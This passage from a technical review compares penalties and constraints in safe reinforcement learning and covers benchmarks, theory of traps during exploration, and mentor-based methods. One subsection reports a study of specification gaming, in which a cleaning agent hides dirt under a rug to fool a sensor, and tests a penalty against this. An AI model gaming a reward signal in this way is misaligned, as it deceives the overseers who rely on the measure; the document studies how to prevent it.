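A limit of zero failures also has to be attainable. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave an agent the impossible task of never touching the ground. The multiplier on that constraint kept growing until the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers kept training stable, but the agent still couldn't meet the limit. A fixed penalty has an advantage here because it still defines a best policy when the agent can't avoid every failure.

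The two sides are therefore often discussing different problems. Nangue Tasse and colleagues want failure to be as unlikely as the environment allows, and a large penalty suits that aim. Ray and colleagues want the agent to take as much risk as the designer finds acceptable, and a fixed penalty may not achieve that at all.

### Does the designer want a coin toss?

Supporters of a single reward can reply that it is strange to want the mixture. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a reward can express a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom, independence, requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when an equal chance of a third outcome is added to both.

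The 5% limit violates this axiom. If the robot must use one route for every trip, the designer prefers the slow route, because the fast one breaks the limit. But if the robot already takes the slow route on three quarters of its trips and the designer chooses the route for the rest, the fast route fits within the limit and earns more, so the designer prefers it. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in their own example. They also show that a limit can violate continuity, the axiom that rules out sudden jumps in preference. In the robot's case, the designer's first choice is the mixture with a quarter of trips on the fast route, but a mixture with slightly more fast trips is unacceptable.

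A designer who can decide how many points to deduct for a crash does not need the mixture. If the deduction is 20 points, the robot nets 6 points per trip by always going fast and 4.5 with the mixture. If the deduction is 50, it nets 4 by always going slow and 3 with the mixture. The mixture makes more sense when the limit comes from outside, for example from a regulator who allows a fleet a set number of crashes per year.

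It does little for the people near the robot on a particular trip, because their risk is 20% rather than 5% once the robot has chosen the fast route.

Szepesvári adds that random decisions are hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving. An engineer can make them reproducible with pseudorandom numbers, but someone still has to explain why the car took the risk on that particular trip. With a deterministic policy, however, the delivery robot would earn 4 points instead of 5.5, and with two or more limits, checking whether any deterministic policy meets them is NP-hard. The proof uses two limits to force the agent to make a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once, and finding such a trip is a well-known hard problem.

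The agent can often compromise within a single policy. When Moskovitz and colleagues limited the height of a simulated walker, the standard method usually produced an agent that either lay on the ground or walked upright and ignored the limit. The agent trained with ReLOAD learned to walk on its knees.

The delivery robot might also have a medium route with a 5% crash rate. If this route earns 6 points, it beats the mixture, and any penalty between about 27 and 40 makes it the best choice, so a fixed penalty can replace the limit. If it earns only 5 points, it is still the best single route within the limit, and a designer who doesn't want the robot to pick routes at random would choose it. But no penalty makes the robot choose it, because the fast route scores higher than the medium route when the penalty is below 30, and the slow route does when the penalty is above 30.

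## What penalties and limits do in training

When the limit is zero, a large enough penalty leads to the same best policy as the limit, but the agent still has to find that policy, and a fixed penalty can make it harder to find. Suppose that early in training the warehouse robot delivers 5 parcels per episode and crashes in 30% of episodes. With a penalty of 100 per crash, it averages 5 − 30 = −25 points, and it would get 0 by staying parked. So it learns to park, even though the careful policy, with 38 parcels and 0.01 crashes per episode, would earn 37. A parked robot gathers no data about driving, so it may never learn that careful driving earns more.

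A multiplier that starts at zero lets the robot learn to drive before crashes become expensive. The company pays for that in broken shelves.

### How training goes wrong

Large penalties also disrupt learning in a neural network. Common learning rules change the network in proportion to its prediction error, so an unexpected −100 changes it a hundred times as much as an unexpected +1. The network's estimates for harmless states near the crash can fall too, and the agent then fails to distinguish a good route from a bad one when they differ by only a parcel or two.

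Multipliers have the opposite problem, because they adjust too late. As the warehouse example showed, λ is still low when crashes begin and still high after they stop, so the cost swings from one side of the limit to the other.

Forgetting can affect both kinds of agent. Many agents learn from a memory of recent steps and overwrite the oldest ones. If the memory holds 10,000 steps and an episode lasts 40, after 250 episodes without a crash there are no crashes left in it. The network keeps changing as it trains on safe states, and nothing corrects its estimates for the dangerous ones. Eventually the agent rates a dangerous action highly again and has to fail again to relearn that it is dangerous. The Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues penalised without blocking kept relapsing in this way. Agents with no such memory are worse off because, as Ray and colleagues point out, they have to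 keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) called this problem reinforcement learning's Sisyphean curse, after the man in Greek myth who has to push the same boulder uphill for ever. Their remedy is *intrinsic fear*. As Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it, the agent trains a second model to predict the probability p that it will reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It then subtracts a multiple of p from the target in Q-learning:

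r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − f · p(s′)

With a fear factor f of 10, the agent loses 3 points in a state with a 30% chance of failure. This deduction comes before the crash, which helps with unviable states, where the real penalty comes too late. But the agent also loses points in states that are close to danger yet safe under a good policy, so the best policy may change.

### Safety Gym and its successor

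In 2019, Ray and colleagues ran the first large comparison of constrained agents, on 18 Safety Gym tasks. A simulated point robot, car or four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million, with three random seeds per task. The base algorithms were Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), both of which keep each policy update small. The table gives averages relative to PPO without a limit.

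| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods came close to the limit but lost most of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but also more than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attributed this remaining excess to errors in CPO's approximations. They also put CPO at a disadvantage by leaving out the failure predictor that gave it a safety margin in its original experiments.

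The four-legged robot learned to walk well without a limit. With a multiplier, its return was 0.00 under PPO and 0.05 under TRPO, a result much like that of the parked warehouse robot. Raising a penalty gradually evidently does not always prevent that outcome.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended these tasks and added a library of 16 algorithms. In six tasks where a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, PPO with a multiplier cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45% compared with plain PPO. The next table averages the paper's figures for each task, with reward again relative to plain PPO.

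| Algorithm | Reward, navigation | Within limit, navigation | Reward, speed | Within limit, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.36 | 14 of 20 | 0.55 | 5 of 6 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.64 | 8 of 20 | 0.57 | 4 of 6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 0.30 | 9 of 20 | 0.61 | 6 of 6 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 8 of 20 | 0.54 | 6 of 6 |

CPO no longer looks weak. It met the limit in every speed task, and in navigation it did about as well as TRPO with a multiplier. During training, PPO with a multiplier spent more time than CPO both far above and far below the limit. The PID version of the multiplier, which Stooke and colleagues designed to damp such swings, was less often far above the limit.

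Rankings like these depend heavily on how the algorithms are implemented. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on a humanoid robot. All three met the limit, but the reward was 0.71 with their own library, 0.36 with another and 0.05 with OpenAI's. That spread is larger than most of the differences between algorithms in the table.

A perfect safety record can also mean that the agent isn't doing anything useful. In the task where the four-legged robot has to reach goals, the PID version's cost and reward were both 0.00.

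### A learned penalty against a limit

Neither benchmark included results for a fixed penalty, so they provide little evidence about the dispute between the two camps. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties directly, beginning with a small grid that had a goal, a wall and one square of lava. The agent got 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and on 25% of steps a random action replaced the one it had chosen. They varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5, training a Q-learning agent for 10,000 episodes and averaging the results over 70 runs.

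With small penalties, the trained agent walked into the lava too often. Large penalties made it safer, but it took longer to settle on a policy. The penalty that the agent set from its own value estimates gave a reasonable balance between safety and training speed. When the grid was more random, the agent settled on larger penalties and took longer, safer routes, but it still failed more often because it started right next to the lava.

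The harder test was Safety Gym's PointGoal1, in which a point robot must reach goals without entering hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the first collision end the episode with a reward of −1. They compared four agents, all using trust-region updates: plain TRPO, TRPO with a multiplier, CPO, and TRPO with the self-set penalty. The constrained agents had a limit of zero, which worked best of the limits tried. Each method had ten runs.

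The constrained agents behaved rather like the one with no limit. They earned high returns in short, risky episodes that often ended in a collision. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less and still reached goals, but its return was lower because agents received reward for every bit of movement towards a goal, and detours earned less.

Ending the episode at the first collision probably favored the penalty. It matches the theory's assumption that failure is final. It also rules out the case where limits are useful, in which the designer tolerates some cost and wants the agent to earn as much reward as it can within that allowance. An episode that ends at the first collision can have a cost of at most 1, so the limit of 25 from Safety Gym, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried, could have no effect. With a limit of zero, the cost is never below the limit, so nothing pushes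 a multiplier down.

They repeated the comparison on the original task, where the episode continues after a collision. The agent with the learned penalty again took the fewest unsafe steps during training, but now it struggled to earn reward. The lost reward matters more than the low number of unsafe steps, because the constrained agents were allowed up to 25 unsafe steps per episode. One likely cause of the lost reward is the rule for setting the penalty. If the robot takes ten steps to cross a hazard and is penalized on each one, the value estimate at the edge of the hazard falls to about minus ten times the penalty, and the rule then makes the next penalty at least that large. The penalty can't grow this way when the episode ends at the first collision, because the robot is penalized only once.

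### How hard to push back

The constrained agents in that test used algorithms from 2017 and 2019. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared a new multiplier method with 11 others, several of them penalty methods, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 and five runs per method.

CSPO adds a temporary penalty to λ whenever the cost is over the limit, as the augmented Lagrangian of Ding and colleagues does, but CSPO sizes the penalty by how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. Suppose the cost is 30 and the limit is 25. If moving the network's parameters by one unit changes the cost by 10, half a unit is enough to get back to the limit, but if it changes the cost by only 1, the agent needs five units. A penalty that doesn't account for this overshoots in the first case and falls short in the second. Because estimates from data are noisy, CSPO corrects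 only a fraction of the excess at a time, 30% in navigation tasks and 85% in locomotion.

| Method | Return and cost, point robot reaching goals | Return and cost, running ant | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 and 23.7 | 3,232 and 24.5 | 9 of 9 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 21.8 and 22.0 | 3,134 and 24.3 | 5 of 9 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 6.4 and 25.1 | 3,190 and 25.3 | 5 of 9 |
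| EPO, a penalty set by a separate network | 20.2 and 24.6 | 2,755 and 13.9 | 8 of 9 |
| IPO, a log barrier | 23.4 and 27.5 | 3,124 and 26.6 | 1 of 9 |

The adaptive penalty in EPO kept the agent within the limit in nearly every task, but it was often too strict. In the five locomotion tasks, EPO's agents used only 11 to 19 of the 25 units allowed, and EPO earned less reward than CSPO in eight of the nine tasks. The log barrier in theory stops the agent from crossing the limit, but the agent crossed it in eight tasks, usually by a small margin. The theory assumes that the agent starts within the limit, and an untrained agent often doesn't.

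In a task with a running cheetah, three other methods earned 37% to 43% more reward than CSPO while staying within the limit. CSPO's lead over the ordinary multiplier is modest in many tasks, at about 3% for the ant and 9% for the point robot.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how often each method broke the limit during training and how many rounds of training it needed to recover. CSPO did well on both. But they counted violations only after the first 30% of training, and an agent that learns about hazards by hitting them is likely to do much of its damage before then.

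### When a weight of 0.01 acts like a weight of 1

The penalty a designer sets may differ in size from the penalty the agent learns from. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, for example, an agent almost stopped visiting lava with a fixed penalty weight of just 0.01. The agent crosses a 10 by 10 grid in which a fifth of the squares are lava, and it earns 1 point at the goal. It also has a battery, which it can recharge by standing still, and it receives a second penalty when the charge drops below 10%.

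This happens because the learning algorithm normalises rewards within a group of episodes, as in the language model training that He and colleagues corrected. Suppose all eight episodes in a group reach the goal and four of them touch lava once. With a lava weight of 0.01, the rewards are 1 and 0.99, which normalise to +1 and −1. A weight of 0.5 gives the same normalised values.

The remedy is to normalise the goal reward and the lava cost separately before weighting them. In the example, the lava cost then contributes ±0.01. With this change, lava visits fell gradually as the fixed weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

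The same correction helped with limits. The researchers limited lava and low battery to a rate of 1% each and trained for 512,000 episodes, with five seeds. When they added up the rewards before normalising them, both rates dropped to almost zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised the rewards separately, the rates rose to about what the limits allowed and the runs differed less from one another. The multipliers no longer control the outcome when the rewards are added up first, though a designer who wants as little lava as possible might prefer that result.

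### Driving and arithmetic

The same paper compares fixed weights and limits on larger models. One test began with a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to drive from recorded human trips. The researchers trained it further to make progress, drive comfortably, avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and go in the right direction. The limits required it to meet each of the last three requirements 99% of the time. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for any scene with a serious violation.

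| Further training | No at-fault collision | On the drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights, rewards added first | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalised separately | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Reward set to zero after any violation | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Limits, rewards added first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
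| Limits, normalised separately | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Training with fixed weights always made the model a worse driver. It drove further but broke more rules, even when 80% of the weight was on staying on the drivable area. The models with limits made less progress than those with fixed weights, but they scored higher overall than the starting model. Neither reached 99% on the drivable area. On a second set of artificial scenes, where the car started from awkward positions, PPO with limits scored 0.536 and the method in the last row scored 0.516.

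The fourth row is the most severe form of penalty, because one violation cancels the credit for everything else the model did well. If every attempt in a group breaks some rule, they all score zero, and the scores don't distinguish a near miss from a much worse failure. The same loss of signal keeps the clumsy warehouse robot parked.

In the language test, Qwen2.5 models of three sizes solved school maths problems. The main reward was for short answers, and the limits covered correctness, the required format and giving a whole number. The researchers compared this approach with GDPO, which combines all the signals using weights set by hand.

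| Model size | Correct, weights | Tokens, weights | Correct, limits | Tokens, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 |

The trade-off between short answers and correct ones has the same form as the one between parcels and crashes, although a wrong sum isn't an accident. Shortening an answer is easier than getting it right. The largest model with fixed weights cut its answers to half the length and got 12 percentage points fewer right. The comparison doesn't rule out that a higher weight on correctness would have prevented this. PPO with a multiplier did slightly better still at the largest size, with 89.1% correct, but worse than both at the two smaller sizes.

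### A penalty that should have been enough

An agent that fails with a fixed penalty may have failed because the penalty was too small. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, were able to check this. They worked on a competition in which one controller has to heat and cool many different simulated buildings. The competition score, where lower is better, weights discomfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each.

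They first used a planner with a model of how each room warms and cools. One version could not choose any setting that the model predicted would leave a room outside its comfort band. The other incurred a penalty for each degree outside the band. In theory, the two behave identically once the penalty exceeds the constraint's optimal multiplier λ, and they did match at high penalties. In the units of the score, λ was about 0.15, so the competition's weight of 0.6 was about four times what was needed.

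Tests of the planner also showed why a penalty chosen in one setting may not work as well in another. The best penalty on 30 training scenarios was 3.9% worse than the strict rule on 48 new buildings, and 11.6% worse in the Phoenix climate. A lower penalty that was only 7.5% worse on the training scenarios was 379% worse on the new buildings, because comfort is harder to maintain in some buildings. The strict rule needed no adjustment. But when Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores as if comfort mattered very little, the penalty did better by up to 28%, because the strict rule maintained comfort even when it wasn't worth it.

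They then trained PPO agents without a planner, in three ways. The first kept the competition's weight on discomfort. The second multiplied that weight by λ, which started at 1 and rose while discomfort was above a threshold. The third used *projection*, in which a model of the room was used to replace each action with the nearest one that should keep the temperature in the band. The table shows discomfort and total loss, in thousandths per step, on four building and climate combinations not used in training.

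| Training steps | Fixed weight: discomfort, loss | Multiplier: discomfort, loss | Projection: discomfort, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9, 92.3 | 21.3, 93.2 | 0.14, 61.4 |
| 400,000 | 5.7, 49.9 | 2.2, 46.6 | 0.10, 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 10.1, 48.7 | 0.6, 37.8 | 0.12, 40.0 |
| 3 million | 21.2, 47.1 | 1.6, 28.0 | 0.13, 57.2 |

After 3 million steps, the agent with the fixed weight left people about as uncomfortable as it had at the start, even though the weight was four times what was needed to make the right policy the best one. So a penalty can be large enough in principle and still be too small for the agent to learn that policy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak, since all the rooms in a building shared one reward and a single cold room hardly changed it. The multiplier amplified that signal, reaching 19 to 30 within 400,000 steps and ending at 50 in one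 run and 61 in the other.

The experiments didn't include a fixed weight of 30 or 50 times the original, which might have worked as well as the multiplier. The multiplier was still rising at the end, because discomfort in training fell below the threshold only when the simulated building was nearly empty. The last two rows are based on only two runs per method.

Projection kept people comfortable from the beginning, but after about 1.3 million steps the agent used more and more energy. Chen and colleagues don't know why. One possibility is that the agent attributes the results to the action it proposed, although the building received a different one. Wendl and colleagues avoided a similar problem in SOOPER by ending simulated episodes at the point where the fallback would take over.

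### Penalising a shortcut

The designer of a penalty has to know what to penalise. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5 by 5 room with four dirty squares and a bin. A sensor rewards the agent for every square that looks clean. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or hide the dirt under a rug. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's reward alone, the agent covered two squares and delivered no dirt to the bin.

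Osei then subtracted 2 points for covering dirt and 2 for still holding dirt at the end of the episode. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. But it also had the advantages of training for 800 episodes and drawing half of every training batch from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Both agents trained and ran on a single layout.

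In an earlier version, the agent also forgot those demonstrations. Osei had kept them in the same 10,000-step memory as the agent's own experience. New experience overwrote them, and the agent's cleaning slipped back towards the first agent's. Storing them separately solved the problem.

The agent also finished its final run still holding one piece of dirt. Discounting may explain this. Picking up dirt earns 1 point immediately, but with γ = 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes 14 steps later is discounted to 0.98.

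Although the title speaks of constrained learning, Osei used a fixed penalty throughout. A limit appears only in the theory. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the agent's hands, so

sensor gain = dirt delivered + cost

If the environment stops the agent after K units of cost, the amount delivered is at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei leaves this version to future work. The guarantee is exact because the room is simple enough for the cost to cover every possible shortcut. Neither a penalty nor a limit would apply to a shortcut that the cost left out.

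### What the experiments agree on

In the heating, driving and maths tests, agents with an adjustable penalty met the requirement better than agents with a fixed one. But the fixed penalties were guesses, and each test tried only one or two. Designers could search for a better value, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues did on their lava grid. Searching in a simulator takes computing time, but on a real warehouse floor the agent would crash while trying out each value.

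More recent penalty methods also adjust the penalty during training. The penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues follows the agent's value estimates and can only grow, while a multiplier follows the excess cost and can also shrink. The learned penalty is therefore better for failures that should never happen, and the multiplier is better for costs the designer will accept in moderation.

Neither kind of signal prevents the agent's early failures. In Safety Gym, agents with a multiplier still accumulated about a quarter of the cost of agents with no limit over all of training. The heating agent with a multiplier caused about 150 times as much discomfort at the start as the one with projection, and did no better than the agent with a fixed weight. Projection worked from the start because it came with a model of the room, much as SOOPER came with a fallback policy. Prior knowledge seems to affect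 failures during training more than the choice between a penalty and a limit.

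## Can an agent learn where the hazards are without meeting them?

An agent with a fallback policy or a model of the room can avoid many early failures because somebody already knows something about the hazards. Suppose nobody does. A robot switches on in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a depot with plenty of work, and the other to a stairwell that the robot can't climb out of. The robot can't see behind the doors or come back through either of them.

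Plaut and colleagues call this the Heaven or Hell problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, works out the regret for an earlier version by Marcus Hutter. If the depot pays 1 point per step and the stairwell pays nothing, the expected regret after m steps is:

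| Robot's choice | Depot behind door A | Depot behind door B |
|---|---|---|
| Door A | 0 | m |
| Door B | m | 0 |
| Door A with probability p, otherwise door B | (1 − p)m | pm |

Whatever p is, the regret is at least m/2 in one of the two buildings, so the average regret per step never shrinks. More computing power doesn't help, because every useful observation comes after the decision. A larger penalty or a stricter limit doesn't help either, because the robot can know exactly how bad the stairwell is without knowing where it is.

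Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for low regret in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, for example because they explore at random. Not every irreversible step leads to a trap, though. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of stirring cream into coffee, which many people want even though it can't be undone.

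### Asking for less than low regret

A designer could require only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Researchers call this *asymptotic optimality*. With rewards and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the best achievable value and its own value tends to zero, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer could simulate. The weak version requires this only of the average gap over time. Both versions allow an agent to fall into a trap. A robot at the bottom of the stairwell counts as optimal because nothing it could do there would earn more reward.

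Cohen and colleagues prove that even this lenient goal is dangerous. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent has no recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than a negligible chance. The agent is therefore either destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they call incapacitation. A robot that can no longer reach any ledge, road or power line probably can't do much useful work.

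The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again:

1. Suppose the agent has driven down a steep ramp n times and then gives it up for good, although it keeps passing the ramp.
2. Some other computable environment matches the real one in everything the agent has seen, except that the next drive down the ramp brings the maximum reward forever.
3. Since the agent never makes that drive, it behaves identically in both environments. In the second one it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.
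4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore return to the ramp without end. If each drive has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 drives and 0.004% after 1,000.

Step 3 assumes that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1 (the *No Heaven assumption*). If the agent were already getting nearly the maximum reward forever, the imagined environment would offer nothing better and the agent could stop exploring. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because opportunities for destruction may still occur, but ever more rarely.

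One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The theorem gives no time scale, so an agent might work for centuries before it is destroyed. It also covers only agents that treat every computable environment as possible, even one in which driving off a cliff for the thousandth time leads to paradise. A designer can drop that requirement. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers need a different goal for safe exploration, and their own agent, Mentee, aims to match a mentor instead. Leike had described the dilemma less formally in 2016, arguing that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because any of them might hide treasure.

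### Deciding not to look

A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to each environment it might be in and follows the plan with the highest expected return. It explores only when the information seems worth the reward it might lose, so it can stop exploring.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. A second action earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent assigns a 50% chance to this change never coming and a 25% chance to its having already happened. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that tries the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the change is still to come is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the change comes at step 101, the agent keeps earning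 0.5 forever when it could earn 1.

Leike cites a theorem by Laurent Orseau that generalises this example. For any Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments, there is an environment where the agent's value eventually stays half a point below the best possible. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

Reasoning this way doesn't solve the Heaven or Hell problem. If the agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step now, and an unopened door leads to either 1 per step forever (heaven) or 0 (hell), it opens the door whenever it considers heaven more likely. Its safety depends on its initial probabilities, known as its *prior*. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from a given routine probably leads to hell. The agent then never departs from the routine as long as it keeps earning some reward. When predicting bits, such an agent can get stuck with a routine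 that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses this kind of pessimism. Its agent considers all conceivable environments, so it can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the lowest possible reward, −L, from then on. With L = 1,000, giving this a 1% probability lowers the expected reward per step by about 10. When even the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it lets a mentor act. The paper proves that the agent hands over for this reason on only a constant number of steps, however long it runs. The agent also lets the mentor explore on roughly T^(2/3) · log T of the first T steps. The designer doesn't have to list the hazards as long as the mentor knows how to deal with them.

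### When caution is necessary and when it fails

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that is better off than the robot in the corridor because it can always abstain for a reward of 0. They prove two negative results for this setting. L is again the most the reward for committing can change per unit of distance from familiar conditions.

The first concerns any algorithm that commits on the first step whatever the input. Let the reward for committing at distance R be 1 − LR. Abstaining earns 0, so the first commitment loses at least LR − 1 compared with the better choice. If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, so is the expected regret from this one step. The average can be infinite even when most inputs are close. Suppose the chance of a distance of R or more is 1/R. Half the inputs are then within a distance of 2, but distances from 1 to 10 contribute 2.3 to the average, distances from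 10 to 100 contribute another 2.3, and each further tenfold range adds the same amount.

Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first doesn't help, and neither does committing at random with a fixed probability. The agent has to consider how unfamiliar the input is. The average loss can be infinite only if extreme inputs are fairly common. For example, if the average distance is 5 and L is 1, the first commitment loses at most 5 on average.

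For the second result, every input in a run of T steps is at distance T. Two reward functions are consistent with everything the agent knows. Under one, committing always earns 1, and under the other it earns 1 − LT. The agent can't find out which is true by abstaining. Take T = 1,000 and L = 1:

- An agent that never commits loses 1,000 points if committing is good.
- An agent that commits even once loses at least 999 points if committing is bad.

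If both cases are equally likely, any algorithm loses at least about 500 points on average, or half a point per step. A longer run doesn't reduce the loss per step, so no method can learn here, however cautious it is.

Smoothness doesn't help because the familiar conditions are too far away. If committing in familiar conditions earns 1 and L is 0.1, the agent is guaranteed a positive reward only at distances below 10. It could work its way outwards if it had inputs at distances in between, much as SafeOpt does from one speed to the next, but this agent doesn't choose its inputs.

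### What somebody has to supply

The same difficulty arises when costs are kept separate from rewards. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both keep costs within a limit throughout learning with high probability and have an average regret that tends to zero. This holds even for simple problems with a few actions and no states. They therefore assume that the agent knows a policy strictly within the limit, and note that in many applications doing nothing is such a policy.

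Other researchers make other assumptions:

| Assumption | What it makes possible | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resets, or errors the agent can always undo | The agent can try everything, and its average regret tends to zero | A crash destroys the robot or injures someone |
| A known safe policy with slack | Every policy the agent runs stays within an average limit | The limit is zero, or nobody knows a safe policy |
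| Smoothness | The agent can judge an untried action by similar ones | Danger rises suddenly, safe regions lie far apart, or the state has many dimensions |
| A mentor | The agent learns safe actions without trying dangerous ones | The mentor is absent, too slow or unaware of the danger |
| A simulator | Early failures harm nobody | The simulator omits a hazard or gets the physics wrong |
| Hazards known beforehand | A filter can block dangerous actions from the first step | The list is incomplete, or the agent mispredicts what its actions do |

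Resets keep a failure from being final, but the agent still has to meet hazards to learn about them. Leike proves a similar result for environments without resets, provided that the agent can recover. This means that even after following the worst possible policy, it can switch to the best one and regain almost everything, with the shortfall tending to zero over time. A robot in a stairwell can't recover in this way. Where recovery is possible, and under some conditions on discounting, an agent that becomes optimal on average also has average regret that tends to zero.

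Slack doesn't prevent the agent from meeting hazards either. Liaw and Plaut point out that methods of this kind usually assume a known amount of slack and a bound on the harm from any single step. Together, these let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. The warehouse robot's occasional episodes with an untested policy could all end in crashes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses slack to ensure that the agent always has at least one policy it is allowed to run. The agent may run only policies that meet the limit in all of its sampled models of the environment, and the policies it knows at the start meet the limit with a margin.

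A filter built with knowledge of the hazards can prevent the first failure, but it must also predict what each action will do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, notes that the guarantees of such filters, called shields, depend on a valid model of the dynamics and on continuous enforcement. The survey says such a model is hard to obtain for robots that handle objects, because the result of an action depends heavily on the details of contact.

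Mentors, simulators and lists of hazards all give the agent knowledge that somebody else already has. If risk varies smoothly between situations, the agent can extend that knowledge to similar ones, but it still needs somewhere safe to start.

### One failure for each hazard

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that an agent without a model cannot avoid every failure, and they limit the number. In their simplest setting, the agent repeatedly chooses from K actions, M of which sometimes cause damage. It stops using an action once that action causes damage, so it never discards a safe action, and an unsafe one with damage probability μ lasts for 1/μ uses on average.

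Suppose the warehouse robot has 20 short cuts, three of which are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1%. It uses them 2, 10 and 100 times on average before it discards them. That makes 112 uses of unsafe short cuts but only three accidents, one for each. If the robot picks at random among the remaining short cuts, the average number of uses until it has found all the unsafe ones is at most

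(M + (K − M) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M))/μ_low

where μ_low is the lowest damage probability among the unsafe actions. This comes to about 3,400 uses. The published theorem replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M with ln(M + 1), which is smaller, so its bound can be too low.

Regret in problems like this normally grows without limit, because the agent has to keep comparing actions with similar average rewards. Learning that a short cut is unsafe is easier, because a single accident proves it. But the robot can't tell when it has found the last unsafe short cut, because the one with a 1% risk looks exactly like a safe one until it causes an accident.

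Tolerating a small risk of damage from each action can lead to far more accidents during learning than tolerating none, because a single accident no longer shows that an action is unsafe. Suppose the agent has to discard actions with a damage probability above 10% and keep at least 95% of those at or below 5%. Castellano and colleagues give a statistical test for this, with a bound of about 146 uses of each unsafe action on average. An action with an 11% risk could cause about 16 accidents over that many uses.

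In an environment with states, the agent marks a combination of state and action as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. The marks spread back from the accident to the states where it became unavoidable, and the agent learns them separately from the reward. The average number of samples until it has marked every unsafe combination is at most

(lag + 1) · (SA/ρ) · ln(SA + 1)

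Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and the lag is the longest delay before the damage from an unsafe action can appear. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, ρ = 0.01 and a lag of 10, the bound is about 47 million samples. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose.

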